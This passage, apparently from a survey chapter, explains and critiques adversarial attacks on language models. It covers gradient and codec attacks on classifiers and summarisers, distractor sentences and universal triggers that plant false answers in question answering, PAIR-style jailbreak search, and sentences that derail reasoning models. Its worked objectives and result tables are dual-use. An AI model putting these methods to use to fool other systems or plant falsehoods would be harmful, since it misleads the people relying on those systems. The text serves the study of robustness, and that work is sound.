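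HotFlip makes several changes by using a beam search and recalculating the gradient after each change. With a beam of width $b$ and up to $r$ changes, it needs on the order of $br$ forward passes and as many backward passes. Trying every swap on the victim would take $brL|V|$ forward passes, where $L$ is now the length of the text and $|V|$ the size of the alphabet. For a text of 200 characters, an alphabet of 70, a beam of ten and 20 changes, HotFlip needs about 200 forward and 200 backward passes, while trying every swap would take 2.8 million forward passes.

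HotFlip was most effective against a classifier that read text character by character. On AG News, it succeeded on more than 90% of items, even when Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only wrong labels given with at least 90% confidence. In a report on the centenary of Soweto, replacing "mood" with "mooP" changed the label from world news to science and technology. Readers can usually recover a misspelt word, and crowd workers' median accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 85.7% on the altered items.

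The same method found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps against a word-level sentiment classifier, or 2% of the sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. In one of them, it changed "good" to "terrific" in the remark that "Enigma" was a good name for such an obtuse film. The low rate is probably due more to the constraints than to the gradient, since strict constraints also made TextFooler's greedy search fail on most reviews. Ebrahimi and colleagues add that a character-level model has to compute a representation for any string, so a single typing error can place a word next to an unrelated one. For example, changing "past" to "pas!t" put it closest to "pasturing".

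### Seq2Sick: moving embeddings and rounding them to words

In *Seq2Sick*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) attacked models that translate or summarise text. They adjusted the word embeddings of the input, then mapped them back to real words. In one kind of attack, they tried to make chosen keywords appear in the output.

The simplest way to do this is to optimise the vectors freely and replace each one with the nearest word's embedding at the end. Cheng and colleagues tried this on 100 news sentences, and it never produced the keywords. The optimised vectors lay far from any real embedding, so the final rounding undid the attack. Seq2Sick instead rounds after every gradient step, a method known as projected gradient descent. Its objective is

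$$\min_{\delta} \; L(X + \delta) + \lambda_1 \sum_i \lVert \delta_i \rVert + \lambda_2 \sum_i \min_{w \in \mathbb{W}} \lVert x_i + \delta_i - w \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i + \delta_i \in \mathbb{W}$$

where $X$ is the sequence of original embeddings $x_i$, $\delta_i$ is the movement of word $i$, $\mathbb{W}$ is the set of all word embeddings, and $L$ is now a loss that falls as the attack nears its goal. The last term pulls each vector towards a real word.

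The middle term, called group lasso, keeps the number of changed words small. It shortens each word's movement by a fixed amount and sets any movement smaller than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.3, a word that has moved by 1.0 ends up 0.7 from where it started, while a word that has moved by 0.2 goes back to where it started. Penalising the square of each movement instead would make all the movements smaller but leave nearly every word slightly displaced.

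Rounding after each step makes the step size important, as the embeddings from the HotFlip example show. The attacker moves "Perfect" along the gradient of the victim's loss, (−0.3, 0.2), and rounds to the nearest of the five words:

| Step size | Vector after the step | Nearest word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1.85, 1.10) | Perfect |
| 2 | (1.4, 1.4) | Flawless |
| 4 | (0.8, 1.8) | Spotless |

With a step size of 0.5, the vector returns to "Perfect" every time, so repeated small steps never change the word. Large steps do change words, but the gradient is a less reliable guide to their effect.

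On Gigaword, a dataset of news sentences averaging 30 words, Seq2Sick got one chosen keyword into the summary 99.8% of the time by changing about two words. With three keywords, it succeeded 43.0% of the time and changed almost nine words. Cheng and colleagues' own measurements give reason to doubt their conclusion that the altered sentences keep their syntax. On another news dataset, average perplexity rose from 102 to 160 with one keyword and to 352 with two. One altered sentence reads that President Milošević "has jean-sebastien most units of his army back to their barracks".

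Some of the attack's successes may not be errors by the model. To make a summary contain "police arrest", the attack rewrote a sentence about food shortages to include "north detectives is apprehended its fourth winter". The model summarized this as north police arresting the fourth winter, which is a reasonable summary of the nonsense it received. To check that the meaning had survived, Cheng and colleagues ran 500 sentences through a sentiment classifier, and the label changed for only 2.2%. But the subject of a news sentence can change entirely without changing the sentiment, so this test would miss most changes in meaning.

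### GBDA: optimising a distribution over tokens

Guo and colleagues called their method GBDA, for gradient-based distributional attack. It searches for a probability distribution from which many altered texts can be drawn, rather than for a single altered text. For a text of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the attacker adjusts an $n \times V$ table of numbers, $\Theta$. Each row corresponds to one position in the text, and the softmax turns it into a probability for each token in the vocabulary.

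The search starts close to the original text. Each row is zero except at the original token's entry, which is set to 12 or 15. With a vocabulary of 30,000, the original token starts with a probability of about 84% or 99%, respectively.

To get a gradient, GBDA gives the victim a weighted mixture of embeddings at each position, much as T3 does during its search. The weights come from the Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the logits:

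$$\tilde{\pi}_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left((\Theta_{ij} + g_{ij})/T\right)}{\sum_{v} \exp\left((\Theta_{iv} + g_{iv})/T\right)}$$

The noise $g_{ij}$ follows a Gumbel distribution, and $T$ is the temperature. With Gumbel noise, if the attacker always took the token with the highest noisy logit, each token would be chosen with exactly its probability under $\Theta$.

Suppose "Perfect" has a value of 2.0 at one position and "Spotless" has 1.0, so their probabilities are 73% and 27%. If the noise in one draw is 0.2 for "Perfect" and 1.5 for "Spotless", the noisy values are 2.2 and 2.5. At a temperature of 0.5, "Spotless" gets 65% of the weight in that draw, although it is the less likely word. If such draws lower the loss, the update raises the value for "Spotless". Across draws, the victim receives many different mixtures near the corners of the space, where real texts lie, instead of a single average.

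The full objective adds penalties for poor fluency and for changes in meaning:

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{\pi}}\left[\ell(\tilde{\pi}, y; h) + \lambda_{\text{lm}} \, \mathrm{NLL}(\tilde{\pi}) + \lambda_{\text{sim}} \, \rho(x, \tilde{\pi})\right]$$

The first term is the margin loss from the first section. $\mathrm{NLL}$, the negative log-likelihood, measures how poorly a language model predicts each token from those before it, and $\rho$ is one minus the BERTScore between the original and the mixture. Guo and colleagues set $\lambda_{\text{lm}}$ to 1 and $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ to between 20 and 200. When $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ is 100, a fall of 0.01 in BERTScore adds as much to the loss as one unit of the victim's margin. The language model has to split text into the same tokens as the victim, so they trained a new one on Wikipedia text to attack BERT.

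After 100 updates, the attacker draws up to 100 texts from the distribution and stops at the first one that fools the victim. Drawing many texts helps compensate for the gap between mixtures and real words. If a successful combination of words has a 5% probability, the chance of drawing it at least once in 100 tries is more than 99%.

The table below shows GBDA's results against BERT in this white-box setting. The third column shows accuracy under attack, calculated with the formula from the first section, and the last shows cosine similarity, measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder.

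| Dataset | Accuracy before and after | Implied success rate | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia (encyclopaedia articles) | 99.2% → 7.1% | 93% | 0.80 |
| AG News | 95.1% → 3.5% | 96% | 0.80 |
| Yelp | 97.3% → 4.4% | 95% | 0.94 |
| IMDB | 93.0% → 1.8% | 98% | 0.96 |
| MNLI (textual entailment), changing the hypothesis | 84.6% → 5.5% | 93% | 0.82 |

GBDA relies on the two penalties and sets no hard limits on meaning, grammar or the number of changes. Reviews get high similarity scores partly because they are long, so a few altered words have little effect on the embedding. In a short text, one altered word can change the meaning, though Guo and colleagues describe the changes as minimal. In one entailment example, "There is no assigned value for maximum pesticide concentration" became "There is varying assigned value". In another, "There isn't a fair representation of board members"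 became "There isn also a fair representation". Both edits remove a negation, which could easily change the correct answer.

The fluency penalty does prevent garbled words, such as the "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations" that appeared in a news item about Turkey and the European Union when it was altered without the penalty. The item altered with the penalty was readable, but the talks were now with Barcelona. GBDA can also only replace tokens, not insert or delete them, so it cannot change the length of a sentence.

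Text crafted against GPT-2 also transferred well to other models. Besides lowering BERT's accuracy, as described in the first section, it lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, from 94.7% to 10.7% on AG News. But the attacker could submit up to 1,000 samples per text, and the altered texts were less faithful to the originals. Average similarity for BERT on AG News was 0.69, compared with 0.80 in the white-box attack and 0.75 for the word-level method BAE. A weaker similarity penalty produced larger changes that transferred better.

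### TextGrad: choosing positions and words together

For a text of 20 tokens, GBDA adjusts $20 \times 30{,}000 = 600{,}000$ numbers, although a successful attack usually changes only a few words. *TextGrad* reduces the problem by asking a masked language model for a short list of candidates at each position. It then optimises two sets of variables. One, $z$, determines which positions to change, and the other, $u$, determines which candidate $\hat{s}_i(u_i)$ to put there:

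$$x'_i = (1 - z_i)\, x_i + z_i\, \hat{s}_i(u_i), \qquad \sum_i z_i \le k$$

The attack may change at most $k$ tokens. With 50 candidates per position, 20 tokens require 20 values of $z$ and 1,000 of $u$. During the search, these values are fractions between 0 and 1, and random draws turn them into yes-or-no choices before the text goes to the victim model. The attack loss stays at zero once the victim model gives a wrong output, so from then on only the fluency penalty guides the search.

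HotFlip compares positions when choosing a swap, so *TextGrad*'s criticism that HotFlip neglects the choice of positions is only partly fair. *OutFlip* (2021), a method for generating out-of-domain queries, describes word-level HotFlip as using a single maximisation to choose both the position and the new word. However, HotFlip chooses one swap at a time, while TextGrad can adjust all the positions jointly.

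The following results are for BERT on film-review sentences from SST-2.

| Attack | Uses gradients | Success rate | Perplexity | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | No | 82.8% | 431 | 1.0 |
| BERT-Attack | No | 86.4% | 411 | 1.7 |
| BAE | No | 86.6% | 287 | 1.2 |
| GBDA | Yes | 85.7% | 314 | 11.4 |
| TextGrad | Yes | 93.5% | 266 | 3.7 |

TextGrad had the highest success rate and the most fluent text, but GBDA did no better than two of the word searches and took about seven to ten times as long. Access to gradients therefore did not by itself make an attack stronger. Guo and colleagues report that GBDA takes about 20 seconds per text, which they describe as similar to BERT-Attack, so its relative speed depends on the setting.

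Researchers later used token gradients to find text that defeats chat models' refusals.

### Replacing the codec with free choices

GBDA and T3 both optimise numbers that determine the logits of every word in a sentence. In GBDA, the attacker sets each logit directly, whereas T3's decoder computes the logits from the latent vector, so the attacker can reach only the combinations that the decoder can produce. For a sentence of seven tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, GBDA adjusts 210,000 numbers, T3(WORD) 2,100 and T3(SENT) 300. A codec attack relies on its decoder for fluency, while GBDA needs a separate language model and a penalty.

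Wang and colleagues compared T3 with other attacks on Yelp reviews, in experiments that predate GBDA. They attacked BERT and a self-attentive model (SAM), an LSTM classifier from 2017 that gives different weights to different words. They tried to make the models give one star to reviews with more than three stars and five stars to reviews with fewer than three. In the transfer tests, they attacked one model with text crafted against the other. The table gives success rates in per cent.

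| Victim and goal | T3(WORD), white-box | Seq2Sick, white-box | T3(WORD), transfer | Seq2Sick, transfer | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, chosen rating | 99.0 | 97.4 | 49.9 | 21.8 | 4.2 |
| BERT, any wrong rating | 99.3 | 98.8 | 68.6 | 51.0 | 31.8 |
| SAM, chosen rating | 95.6 | 93.3 | 51.6 | 33.3 | 11.3 |
| SAM, any wrong rating | 96.7 | 95.2 | 66.9 | 58.3 | 39.5 |

The rates for the chosen rating are more informative than the rates for any wrong rating, which may be inflated by errors the models made before the attack. The models would seldom mistake a five-star review for a one-star review without an attack.

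All three methods could edit only the sentence placed before the review. TextFooler normally finds the decisive words in a text and replaces them, but here those words were in the review, where it could not change them. It was also limited to near-synonyms, while T3(WORD) could turn "not" into "thieves". It is unclear whether TextFooler queried BERT directly or attacked the other model first. Its 4.2% is therefore weak evidence of how it compares with T3 when both attacks can edit the whole text.

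Seq2Sick is a better comparison because it also uses the victim model's gradients. Using gradients therefore can't explain the difference between its results and T3's, so the comparison tests the codec's effect. With full access to BERT, both attacks nearly always succeeded, so the codec made little difference. In transfer attacks on BERT, T3(WORD) reached the chosen rating more than twice as often as Seq2Sick.

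The codec may not be the reason for that gap. Wang and colleagues adapted Seq2Sick to ratings with the loss

$$L_{\text{target}} = \max_{k} z^{(k)} - z^{(t)}$$

where $z^{(k)}$ is the logit of rating $k$ and $t$ is the chosen rating. This loss reaches zero as soon as the chosen rating has the highest logit, so nothing pushes Seq2Sick any further. T3's loss keeps falling until the chosen rating leads by $\kappa$. A text that only just fools one model is less likely to fool another, which would explain why the two attacks were almost equal in the white-box test but far apart in transfer. Giving Seq2Sick the same margin would have tested this.

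These results also come from T3(WORD), which may not depend much on the trained codec. T3(SENT) was considerably weaker. BERT still rated 36.3% of reviews correctly after T3(SENT) and SAM 19.0%, compared with 0.7% and 3.3% after T3(WORD). When Wang and colleagues transferred adversarial text from BERT to a second BERT with different parameters, with the new sentence at the start of the review, T3(WORD) obtained the chosen rating in 82.0% of cases and T3(SENT) in 21.7%. On sentiment, then, the attack was strong mostly because it could change individual words freely, and representing the whole sentence as one vector, the distinctive feature of codecs, reduced that freedom.

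### SPARTA against GBDA and language models

Zinkovich and colleagues found the opposite ranking in October 2025. They tested SPARTA, a sentence-level codec attack that samples around a query's latent vector, against GBDA, which uses gradients directly, on models that mark objects in photographs. SPARTA did far better, although GBDA had full access to the victim model and SPARTA was given only a score for how well the marked area matched the correct one.

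They also tested two attacks that use the language model Qwen3-32B. In the first, the model writes a single paraphrase with no feedback from the victim. The second is PAIR, a method other researchers developed for jailbreaks. The model writes a paraphrase, receives feedback on how well the victim did on it, and revises the paraphrase up to ten times.

An altered query counted only if it passed the paraphrase filter described earlier. The main score, mean success, averages the success rate over every possible threshold for the relative fall in IoU. If the thresholds run from 0 to 100%, this equals the average relative fall in IoU, with failed attacks counted as zero. For example, if the attack halves the IoU for four queries in ten and fails on the others, the score is 20. Mean success is therefore not comparable with the success rates on classifiers.

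The attacks in the table target versions of LISA, one of these image models. They used 300 examples each from ReasonSeg and LLMSeg-40k, both datasets of questions about images.

| Victim and dataset | GBDA | One paraphrase | PAIR | SPARTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-7B, LLMSeg-40k | 3.2 | 13.5 | 13.0 | 26.6 |
| LISA-7B, ReasonSeg | 6.8 | 11.2 | 14.6 | 25.8 |
| LISA-13B, ReasonSeg | 1.4 | 9.6 | 13.3 | 16.3 |
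| LISA-7B (explanatory), ReasonSeg | 2.8 | 12.5 | 14.6 | 14.0 |
| LISA++ 7B, ReasonSeg | 2.5 | 9.7 | 21.1 | 15.4 |

SPARTA had the highest mean success on all six victim models with LLMSeg-40k and on four of the six with ReasonSeg. PAIR had the highest on the other two. It led by only 0.6 points on the explanatory version of LISA-7B, and SPARTA led there by 26.9% to 23.2% when success required IoU to fall by at least 10%. On LISA++, PAIR led by every measure.

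The filter is a more likely explanation for GBDA's low scores than poor tuning. It rejects texts with odd word choices, and replacing tokens one for one seldom produces a natural paraphrase. Under Guo and colleagues' looser rules for classifiers, GBDA appeared to be one of the strongest attacks. Zinkovich and colleagues replaced its loss with one suited to images and used about 744 GPU-hours to search for good settings on ReasonSeg with a 13-billion-parameter LISA, but GBDA still scored only 1.4 on the test closest to those conditions.

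SPARTA's lead over the language models is less certain, because it had many more attempts. Its settings imply 3,200 queries per text, while PAIR used about ten and the single paraphrase involved no search. Zinkovich and colleagues say they chose ten revisions for PAIR to match SPARTA's number of iterations, but their table of settings lists 100 iterations for SPARTA. Even ten iterations would mean 320 queries. On LISA-7B with LLMSeg-40k, the single paraphrase achieved half of SPARTA's score.

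The filter lets some invalid paraphrases through, and this may also favour attacks that produce many candidates. The evaluation keeps each attack's accepted paraphrase that lowers the IoU most, and a query whose meaning has changed is especially likely to do that. With more candidates, at least one such query is more likely to pass the filter. A human check of the selected paraphrases, with equal numbers of queries for each method, would show how much of SPARTA's advantage remains.

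### Costs and typical failures

The times in the table are *TextGrad*'s measurements on SST-2. The studies of codec attacks used different tasks and hardware, so their times are not comparable.

| | Word search | Direct gradients | Codecs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Usually class probabilities, sometimes only labels | Parameters of the victim, or of another model for a transfer attack | Parameters for T3, probabilities for S2B2, a score for the output for SPARTA |
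| Unit changed | Single words | Characters or words one at a time in HotFlip, tokens at many positions at once in GBDA and TextGrad | A vector for the whole sentence, or one for each word in T3(WORD) |
| Computing cost | 1.0 to 1.7 seconds per text | 3.7 seconds for TextGrad, 11.4 for GBDA | A trained codec, then up to 100 gradient steps per text for T3 or up to thousands of decoded samples for the others |
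| Queries to the victim | From under 100 to several thousand | Repeated forward and backward passes; about 40 to 120 label queries on average when GBDA transferred to BERT on news and reviews | Up to 100 steps per search for T3, 1,000 queries for S2B2, an implied 3,200 for SPARTA |
| Fluency control | Similarity thresholds, parts of speech, candidates from a masked language model | Word constraints in HotFlip, a language-model penalty in GBDA and TextGrad | The decoder's training, and a fixed parse tree in T3 |
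| Typical failure | A synonym for the wrong sense of a word | An edit that removes a negation or changes a name, or a mixture of embeddings that matches no real text | A decoded sentence that has drifted from the original meaning |

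## How are question-answering systems misled by an added sentence?

Word searches, direct gradients and codecs can all alter what a text means. In question answering, this can easily change the correct answer, because the answer usually depends on one or two facts in the passage. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, compare the sentence "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" with a version that changes only the name, to Tadakatsu, and the year, to 1881. The changed sentence no longer answers a question about Tesla.

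Jia and Liang used a concatenation attack, which adds a sentence to the passage. They call the added sentence compatible if it doesn't contradict the correct answer. A compatible sentence can resemble the question as closely as the attacker likes.

Distractors of this kind fool models that overlook a change of meaning. Such a model accepts a sentence about the wrong person or year because it shares words with the question, a weakness Jia and Liang call overstability. Synonym swaps instead exploit what they call oversensitivity, where a model reacts to a change that doesn't affect meaning.

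### AddSent: a false answer to a different question

AddSent, Jia and Liang's main attack, builds the distractor in four steps:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Original question | What ABC division handles domestic television distribution? |
| 1. Alter the question | What NBC division handles foreign television distribution? |
| 2. Choose a false answer | Central Park |
| 3. Combine them into a statement | The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution. |
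| 4. Correct and filter | Crowd workers fix the grammar and reject incompatible sentences |

The program first replaces nouns and adjectives in the question with antonyms from WordNet, and names and numbers with their nearest neighbours in an embedding space. This makes the sentence compatible, because the statement now answers a different question. The program then takes a false answer from a list with one entry for each of 26 answer types, and uses about 50 hand-written rules to turn the question into a statement. Five crowd workers edit each statement, and three others check the results. AddSent tries every approved sentence on the victim model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

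Jia and Liang tested AddSent on 1,000 SQuAD questions and 16 published models. The average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. In 96.6% of the failures they analysed, the model chose its answer from the added sentence. They ran several variants on four of the models:

| Added text | Access to the victim | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76 |
| One approved sentence, chosen at random (AddOneSent) | None | 43 |
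| The worst of up to five approved sentences (AddSent) | Final answers | 31 |
| Ten common words (AddCommon) | Probabilities | 46 |
| Ten words, which may come from the question (AddAny) | Probabilities | 7 |

An attacker can cause most of the drop in F1 without any access to the model. Choosing the sentence that hurts the model's performance most lowers F1 by another 12 points. AddAny is far stronger, but it produces gibberish and may submit thousands of texts to the model per question. Its output also transfers less well to other models. Word sequences optimised against a single BiDAF model reduced that model's F1 to 4.8, but left an ensemble of BiDAF models at 46.4.

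The models' successes also suggest that the models were matching words. The question shared a four-word sequence with the passage in 41.5% of the cases where the BiDAF ensemble resisted AddSent, but in only 21.0% of the cases where it failed. Models were also misled less often on short questions, probably because changing one word of a short question produces a distractor that has little in common with the question.

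### Universal triggers: one addition for every question

AddSent needs a new sentence for each question. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for a single sequence of words that works on any input. An attacker could run the search once and give the result to people who have no access to the victim model. The trigger $a$ minimises the average loss over many texts:

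$$\min_{a} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[L\left(t, h([a; x])\right)\right]$$

Here $t$ is the output the attacker wants and $L$ is the model's loss for that output. The search starts with a trigger made of a repeated word, such as "the", and adds it to every text in a batch. It averages the gradient over the batch and uses HotFlip's estimate to rank replacements for each trigger word. A beam search tests the best candidates, and the process repeats with new batches. On film reviews, the search found "zoning tapping fiennes", which lowered a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

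For question answering, Wallace and colleagues fixed a false answer and optimised only the words around it. They made separate triggers for "why", "who", "when" and "where" questions, and counted a success only if BiDAF gave exactly the false answer. The triggers succeeded on 31.6% of "why" questions, 48.3% of "who" questions, 44.0% of "when" questions and 46.7% of "where" questions, which is about 46% of all 2,455 questions.

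The triggers work partly because the model favors answers of the type the question calls for. When Wallace and colleagues cut each question down to its question word, such as "who?", the model gave the planted answer every time for "who", "when" and "where", and 96.0% of the time for "why". The specific planted answer matters less, since replacing "donald trump" with "jeff dean" in the "who" trigger still gave a success rate of 40.8%.

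The triggers transferred unevenly to a version of BiDAF with different embeddings. The "donald trump" trigger succeeded on only 4.2% of "who" questions, while the "why" trigger's success rate rose to 49.7%. Removing some of the "why" trigger's tokens, with the help of queries to that model, raised its rate to 72.9%. The paper's abstract reports this result as 72%, and it covers only 155 questions.

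Readers and simple filters can spot sequences like "zoning tapping fiennes". *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) both look for triggers that read naturally, but they test them on classification rather than question answering.

### How T3 plants an answer

T3 again optimises the addition separately for each question, by moving vectors in its tree autoencoder. An extractive model chooses a start and an end, so Wang and colleagues add together one margin loss for each:

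$$f(z') = \sum_{j=1}^{2} \max\left(\max_{i \neq t_j} \phi_j(u)_i - \phi_j(u)_{t_j},\; -\kappa\right), \qquad u = [x; D(z', s)]$$

The function $\phi_1$ assigns each position a logit for being the start of the answer, and $\phi_2$ does the same for the end. The attacker wants the answer to start at $t_1$ and end at $t_2$.

Suppose the attacker wants BERT to answer the question "Who ended the series in 1989?" with "Donald Trump", and $\kappa = 0.5$. The logits are invented.

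| | Best other position | Target position | Difference | Term in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | "Jonathan", 6.0 | "Donald", 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| End | "Powell", 5.2 | "Trump", 8.2 | −3.0 | −0.5 |

The loss is 1.0, so the search continues. Without the lower limit of $-\kappa$ on each term, the sum would be −1.5, as if the attack had succeeded, although the model's answer would still start at "Jonathan" in the passage and run into the added sentence. Jia and Liang saw signs of this with BiDAF, which chooses the start and end positions independently. In 5.0% of its failures, the single model marked more than 29 words, the length of the longest correct answer in the development set.

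To build the seed, T3 splits the question into its verb and the verb's arguments, such as who acted and when. It removes the argument that contains the question word, which leaves "someone ended the series in 1989". It then gets the victim model's answer to the question, finds the sentence in the passage that contains this answer, and extracts the argument containing it. T3 replaces the answer in that argument with a false one and substitutes the result for "someone", which gives "Donald Trump ended the series in 1989".

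Unlike AddSent's statement, this seed contradicts the passage, which names Jonathan Powell. The attack depends on the search to change the other words, as in "Donald Trump ends a program on 1988".

The search could also change "Donald Trump", so a gate controls each word $y_j$ in the planted answer:

$$y_j \leftarrow g_1 y_j + g_2 v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is the seed's word at that position. In an answer-targeted attack, $g_1 = 0$ and $g_2 = 1$, so the gate uses the seed's word instead of the decoder's choice. The attacker therefore decides in advance what the victim should answer.

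In a position-targeted attack, $g_1 = 1$ and $g_2 = 0$. The attacker chooses only where in the added sentence the answer should be, and the search can put any words there. This gives the search more freedom, but the resulting answer may be useless to someone who wants to spread a particular falsehood. For the question "Why is majority rule used?", T3(WORD) added "Majority rule reconstructed but our citizens".

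### Results on BERT and BiDAF

Wang and colleagues used the same 1,000 questions as Jia and Liang. The table gives exact match (EM) with the correct answer, so lower scores mean a stronger attack. All T3 results in the table are for T3(WORD).

| Added text | BERT | BiDAF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 60.0 |
| Position-targeted, white-box | 29.3 | 15.0 |
| Answer-targeted, white-box | 43.2 | 21.0 |
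| AddSent | 46.8 | 25.3 |
| Position-targeted, from a model of the same architecture | 32.3 | 18.9 |
| Answer-targeted, from a model of the same architecture | 45.2 | 20.5 |
| Position-targeted, from the other architecture | 52.8 | 29.2 |
| Answer-targeted, from the other architecture | 51.7 | 28.9 |

The position-targeted attack is clearly stronger than AddSent. The answer-targeted attack beats AddSent by only 3.6 points on BERT, which is a small margin for 1,000 questions. The sentence-level version, T3(SENT), left BERT's EM at 49.1, so it did slightly worse than AddSent even though it could use BERT's gradients.

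Wang and colleagues attribute the gap between the two kinds of target to the number of words the search can change. The type of answer may also matter. Wang and colleagues planted "Donald Trump" even for "What did he do to his feet at night?", where a person's name makes no sense. Wallace and colleagues instead matched their planted answers to the question word.

T3's advantage over AddSent depends on having a model much like the victim. Text crafted against a second BERT worked nearly as well as text crafted against the victim. Text crafted against BiDAF was less effective than AddSent, leaving BERT at 51.7 or 52.8 compared with 46.8 for AddSent. The same happened when text crafted against BERT was used on BiDAF. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture would therefore do better with AddSent, although it requires crowd workers.

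The position-targeted attack lowered BERT's F1 from 88.6 to 33.2 and BiDAF's from 70.6 to 17.6. Wang and colleagues argue that BERT is less robust because its score fell by more points (55.4, compared with 53.0). But BERT kept a larger share of its original score, about 37% compared with 25% for BiDAF.

Wang and colleagues also measured how often the victim gave exactly the planted answer:

| Targeted EM | T3(WORD) | T3(SENT) | Universal triggers |
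|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 43.4 | 32.1 | 1.4 |
| BiDAF | 71.2 | 53.3 | 21.2 |

If the scores for T3(WORD) come from the answer-targeted runs in the previous table, BERT gave the correct answer to 43.2% of questions, the planted answer to 43.4% and some other answer to the remaining 13.4%. Most of its wrong answers would then be the ones the attacker planted.

The comparison with universal triggers is less fair than it looks, because T3 runs a new search for every question, while a trigger has to work on all of them. The trigger score of 21.2 for BiDAF is also less than half of what Wallace and colleagues measured. Their triggers covered only four question words, and a random sample of SQuAD includes many other questions, such as those beginning with "what". Wang and colleagues don't explain how they chose each model's triggers or where they placed them.

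### The seed and its place in the passage

The choice of seed affected the results more than any other setting that Wang and colleagues tested. They ran the position-targeted attack on BERT from three kinds of seed, with the same maximum number of steps for each. EM fell from 81.2 to 67.9 when the seed was a random sentence with a false answer added, to 50.6 when it was the passage's own answer sentence with the answer replaced, and to 29.3 when it was a statement built from the question. Only the question-based seed beat AddSent, so the gradient search did not make up for a poor seed. Much of T3's strength on this task comes from the seed's resemblance to the question.

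Wang and colleagues tested the effect of position by moving the added text in their transfer attacks from one BERT model to another. The table gives the share of reviews that received the attacker's chosen rating and, for question answering, the exact match (EM) with the correct answer.

| Task and version | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, T3(WORD), chosen rating (higher is stronger) | 82.0% | 67.8% | 73.9% |
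| Reviews, T3(SENT), chosen rating (higher is stronger) | 21.7% | 17.4% | 22.0% |
| Questions, T3(WORD), EM (lower is stronger) | 31.9 | 39.1 | 32.3 |
| Questions, T3(SENT), EM (lower is stronger) | 42.4 | 51.3 | 47.0 |

The added sentence worked least well in the middle in all four tests. Wang and colleagues suggest that BERT attends more to both ends of a text. The beginning may have worked best on reviews simply because T3 had optimised those sentences for that position. This can't explain the results on questions, where T3 had optimised the sentences for the end but the beginning worked at least as well. Wallace and colleagues saw the reverse with their "why" trigger. They had optimised it for the beginning of the passage, but its success rate rose from 31.6% to 37.4% when they placed it at the end.

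### Does a lack of shared words prevent contradiction?

T3's rule against sharing words with the answer sentence does not guarantee that the added sentence is compatible with the correct answer, although Wang and colleagues say it does. Jia and Liang had already found a counterexample when they checked 100 of AddSent's successes by hand. AddSent had changed "Muslim" to "Islamic", so its sentence still contradicted the correct answer, but a test for shared words would treat these as two different words.

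Changing a word's form has the same effect. In one passage, NBC "had regained the ratings lead" in 1984, and T3 added "Donald Trump networks regain a rating leads on american on 1985". "Regain" and "rating" count as new words, although they mean the same as "regained" and "ratings". Only the change of year keeps the added sentence from contradicting the passage outright, and the rule doesn't require the search to change the most important word.

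The rule can also reject harmless sentences. In Jia and Liang's best-known example, the question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the distractor describes another quarterback's jersey number in Champ Bowl XXXIV. The two sentences share the word "Bowl" but are compatible.

T3 also did not apply the rule to every content word, since its added sentence repeats "majority" and "rule" from the passage's explanation of "the majority rule". A person therefore still has to read the added sentences to check that they are compatible. Jia and Liang's crowd workers did this before the attack, whereas Wang and colleagues checked afterwards whether people still answered correctly.

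### Irrelevant sentences and reasoning models

Models that write out their reasoning before answering can also make mistakes when a problem ends with an unrelated sentence. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences that cause errors when added to any mathematics problem. Their method derives from universal triggers, but a language model writes the candidates, so the search needs no gradients.

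Rajeev and colleagues had GPT-4o add text before or after each problem and check whether the problem still meant the same. DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model that doesn't write out long reasoning, answered the new version, and a judge model compared its answer with the correct one. The process continued for up to 20 attempts. Of the 1,618 problems that DeepSeek V3 had first solved, the attack made it fail on 574, or 35%. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 failed on 114 of those 574 altered problems.

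Rajeev and colleagues checked these failures by hand and found that only 60% of the altered problems kept their original meaning. R1 answered about 80% of those incorrectly, so roughly 55 of the 114 apparently successful attacks caused real errors.

From the successful attacks, they extracted three sentences that could follow any problem:

- "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments."
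- "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives."
- "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

They then tested these on 225 problems. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, and a smaller model trained on R1's outputs had an error rate of 8.0%, 2.83 times its normal rate. The paper describes the effect as an increase of more than 300%, but R1's error rate tripled, a rise of three percentage points.

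Even that figure may overstate the effect, because it counts a problem as a failure if any of the three sentences caused an error. If R1 made errors at random on 1.5% of attempts, it would make at least one error in three attempts at the unaltered problem about 4.4% of the time. The actual rate would be lower because real errors tend to recur on the same hard problems, but repeated attempts could still explain part of the rise.

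Single sentences had smaller effects. If the results table lists them in the order above, the sentence about cats did not increase R1's error rate and increased the smaller model's by 24%. According to the abstract, however, it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. The published example for the third sentence is also doubtful. In that problem, Bob and Jim together weigh 200 pounds, and Bob's weight minus three times Jim's is a quarter of Bob's weight. The paper gives the model's answer as 171.43 before the attack and 160, which is correct, after it.

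The added sentences may also make answers longer and therefore more expensive. Responses grew to more than one and a half times their original length in 28.0% of cases for R1, 26.4% for OpenAI's o1 and 16.8% for o3-mini. But a model's responses to the same problem vary in length, and Rajeev and colleagues don't report how often responses grew this much without an added sentence. All these figures come from the paper's first version, from March 2025, which was revised that July, and the models date from that period or earlier.

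### Distractors in retrieved passages

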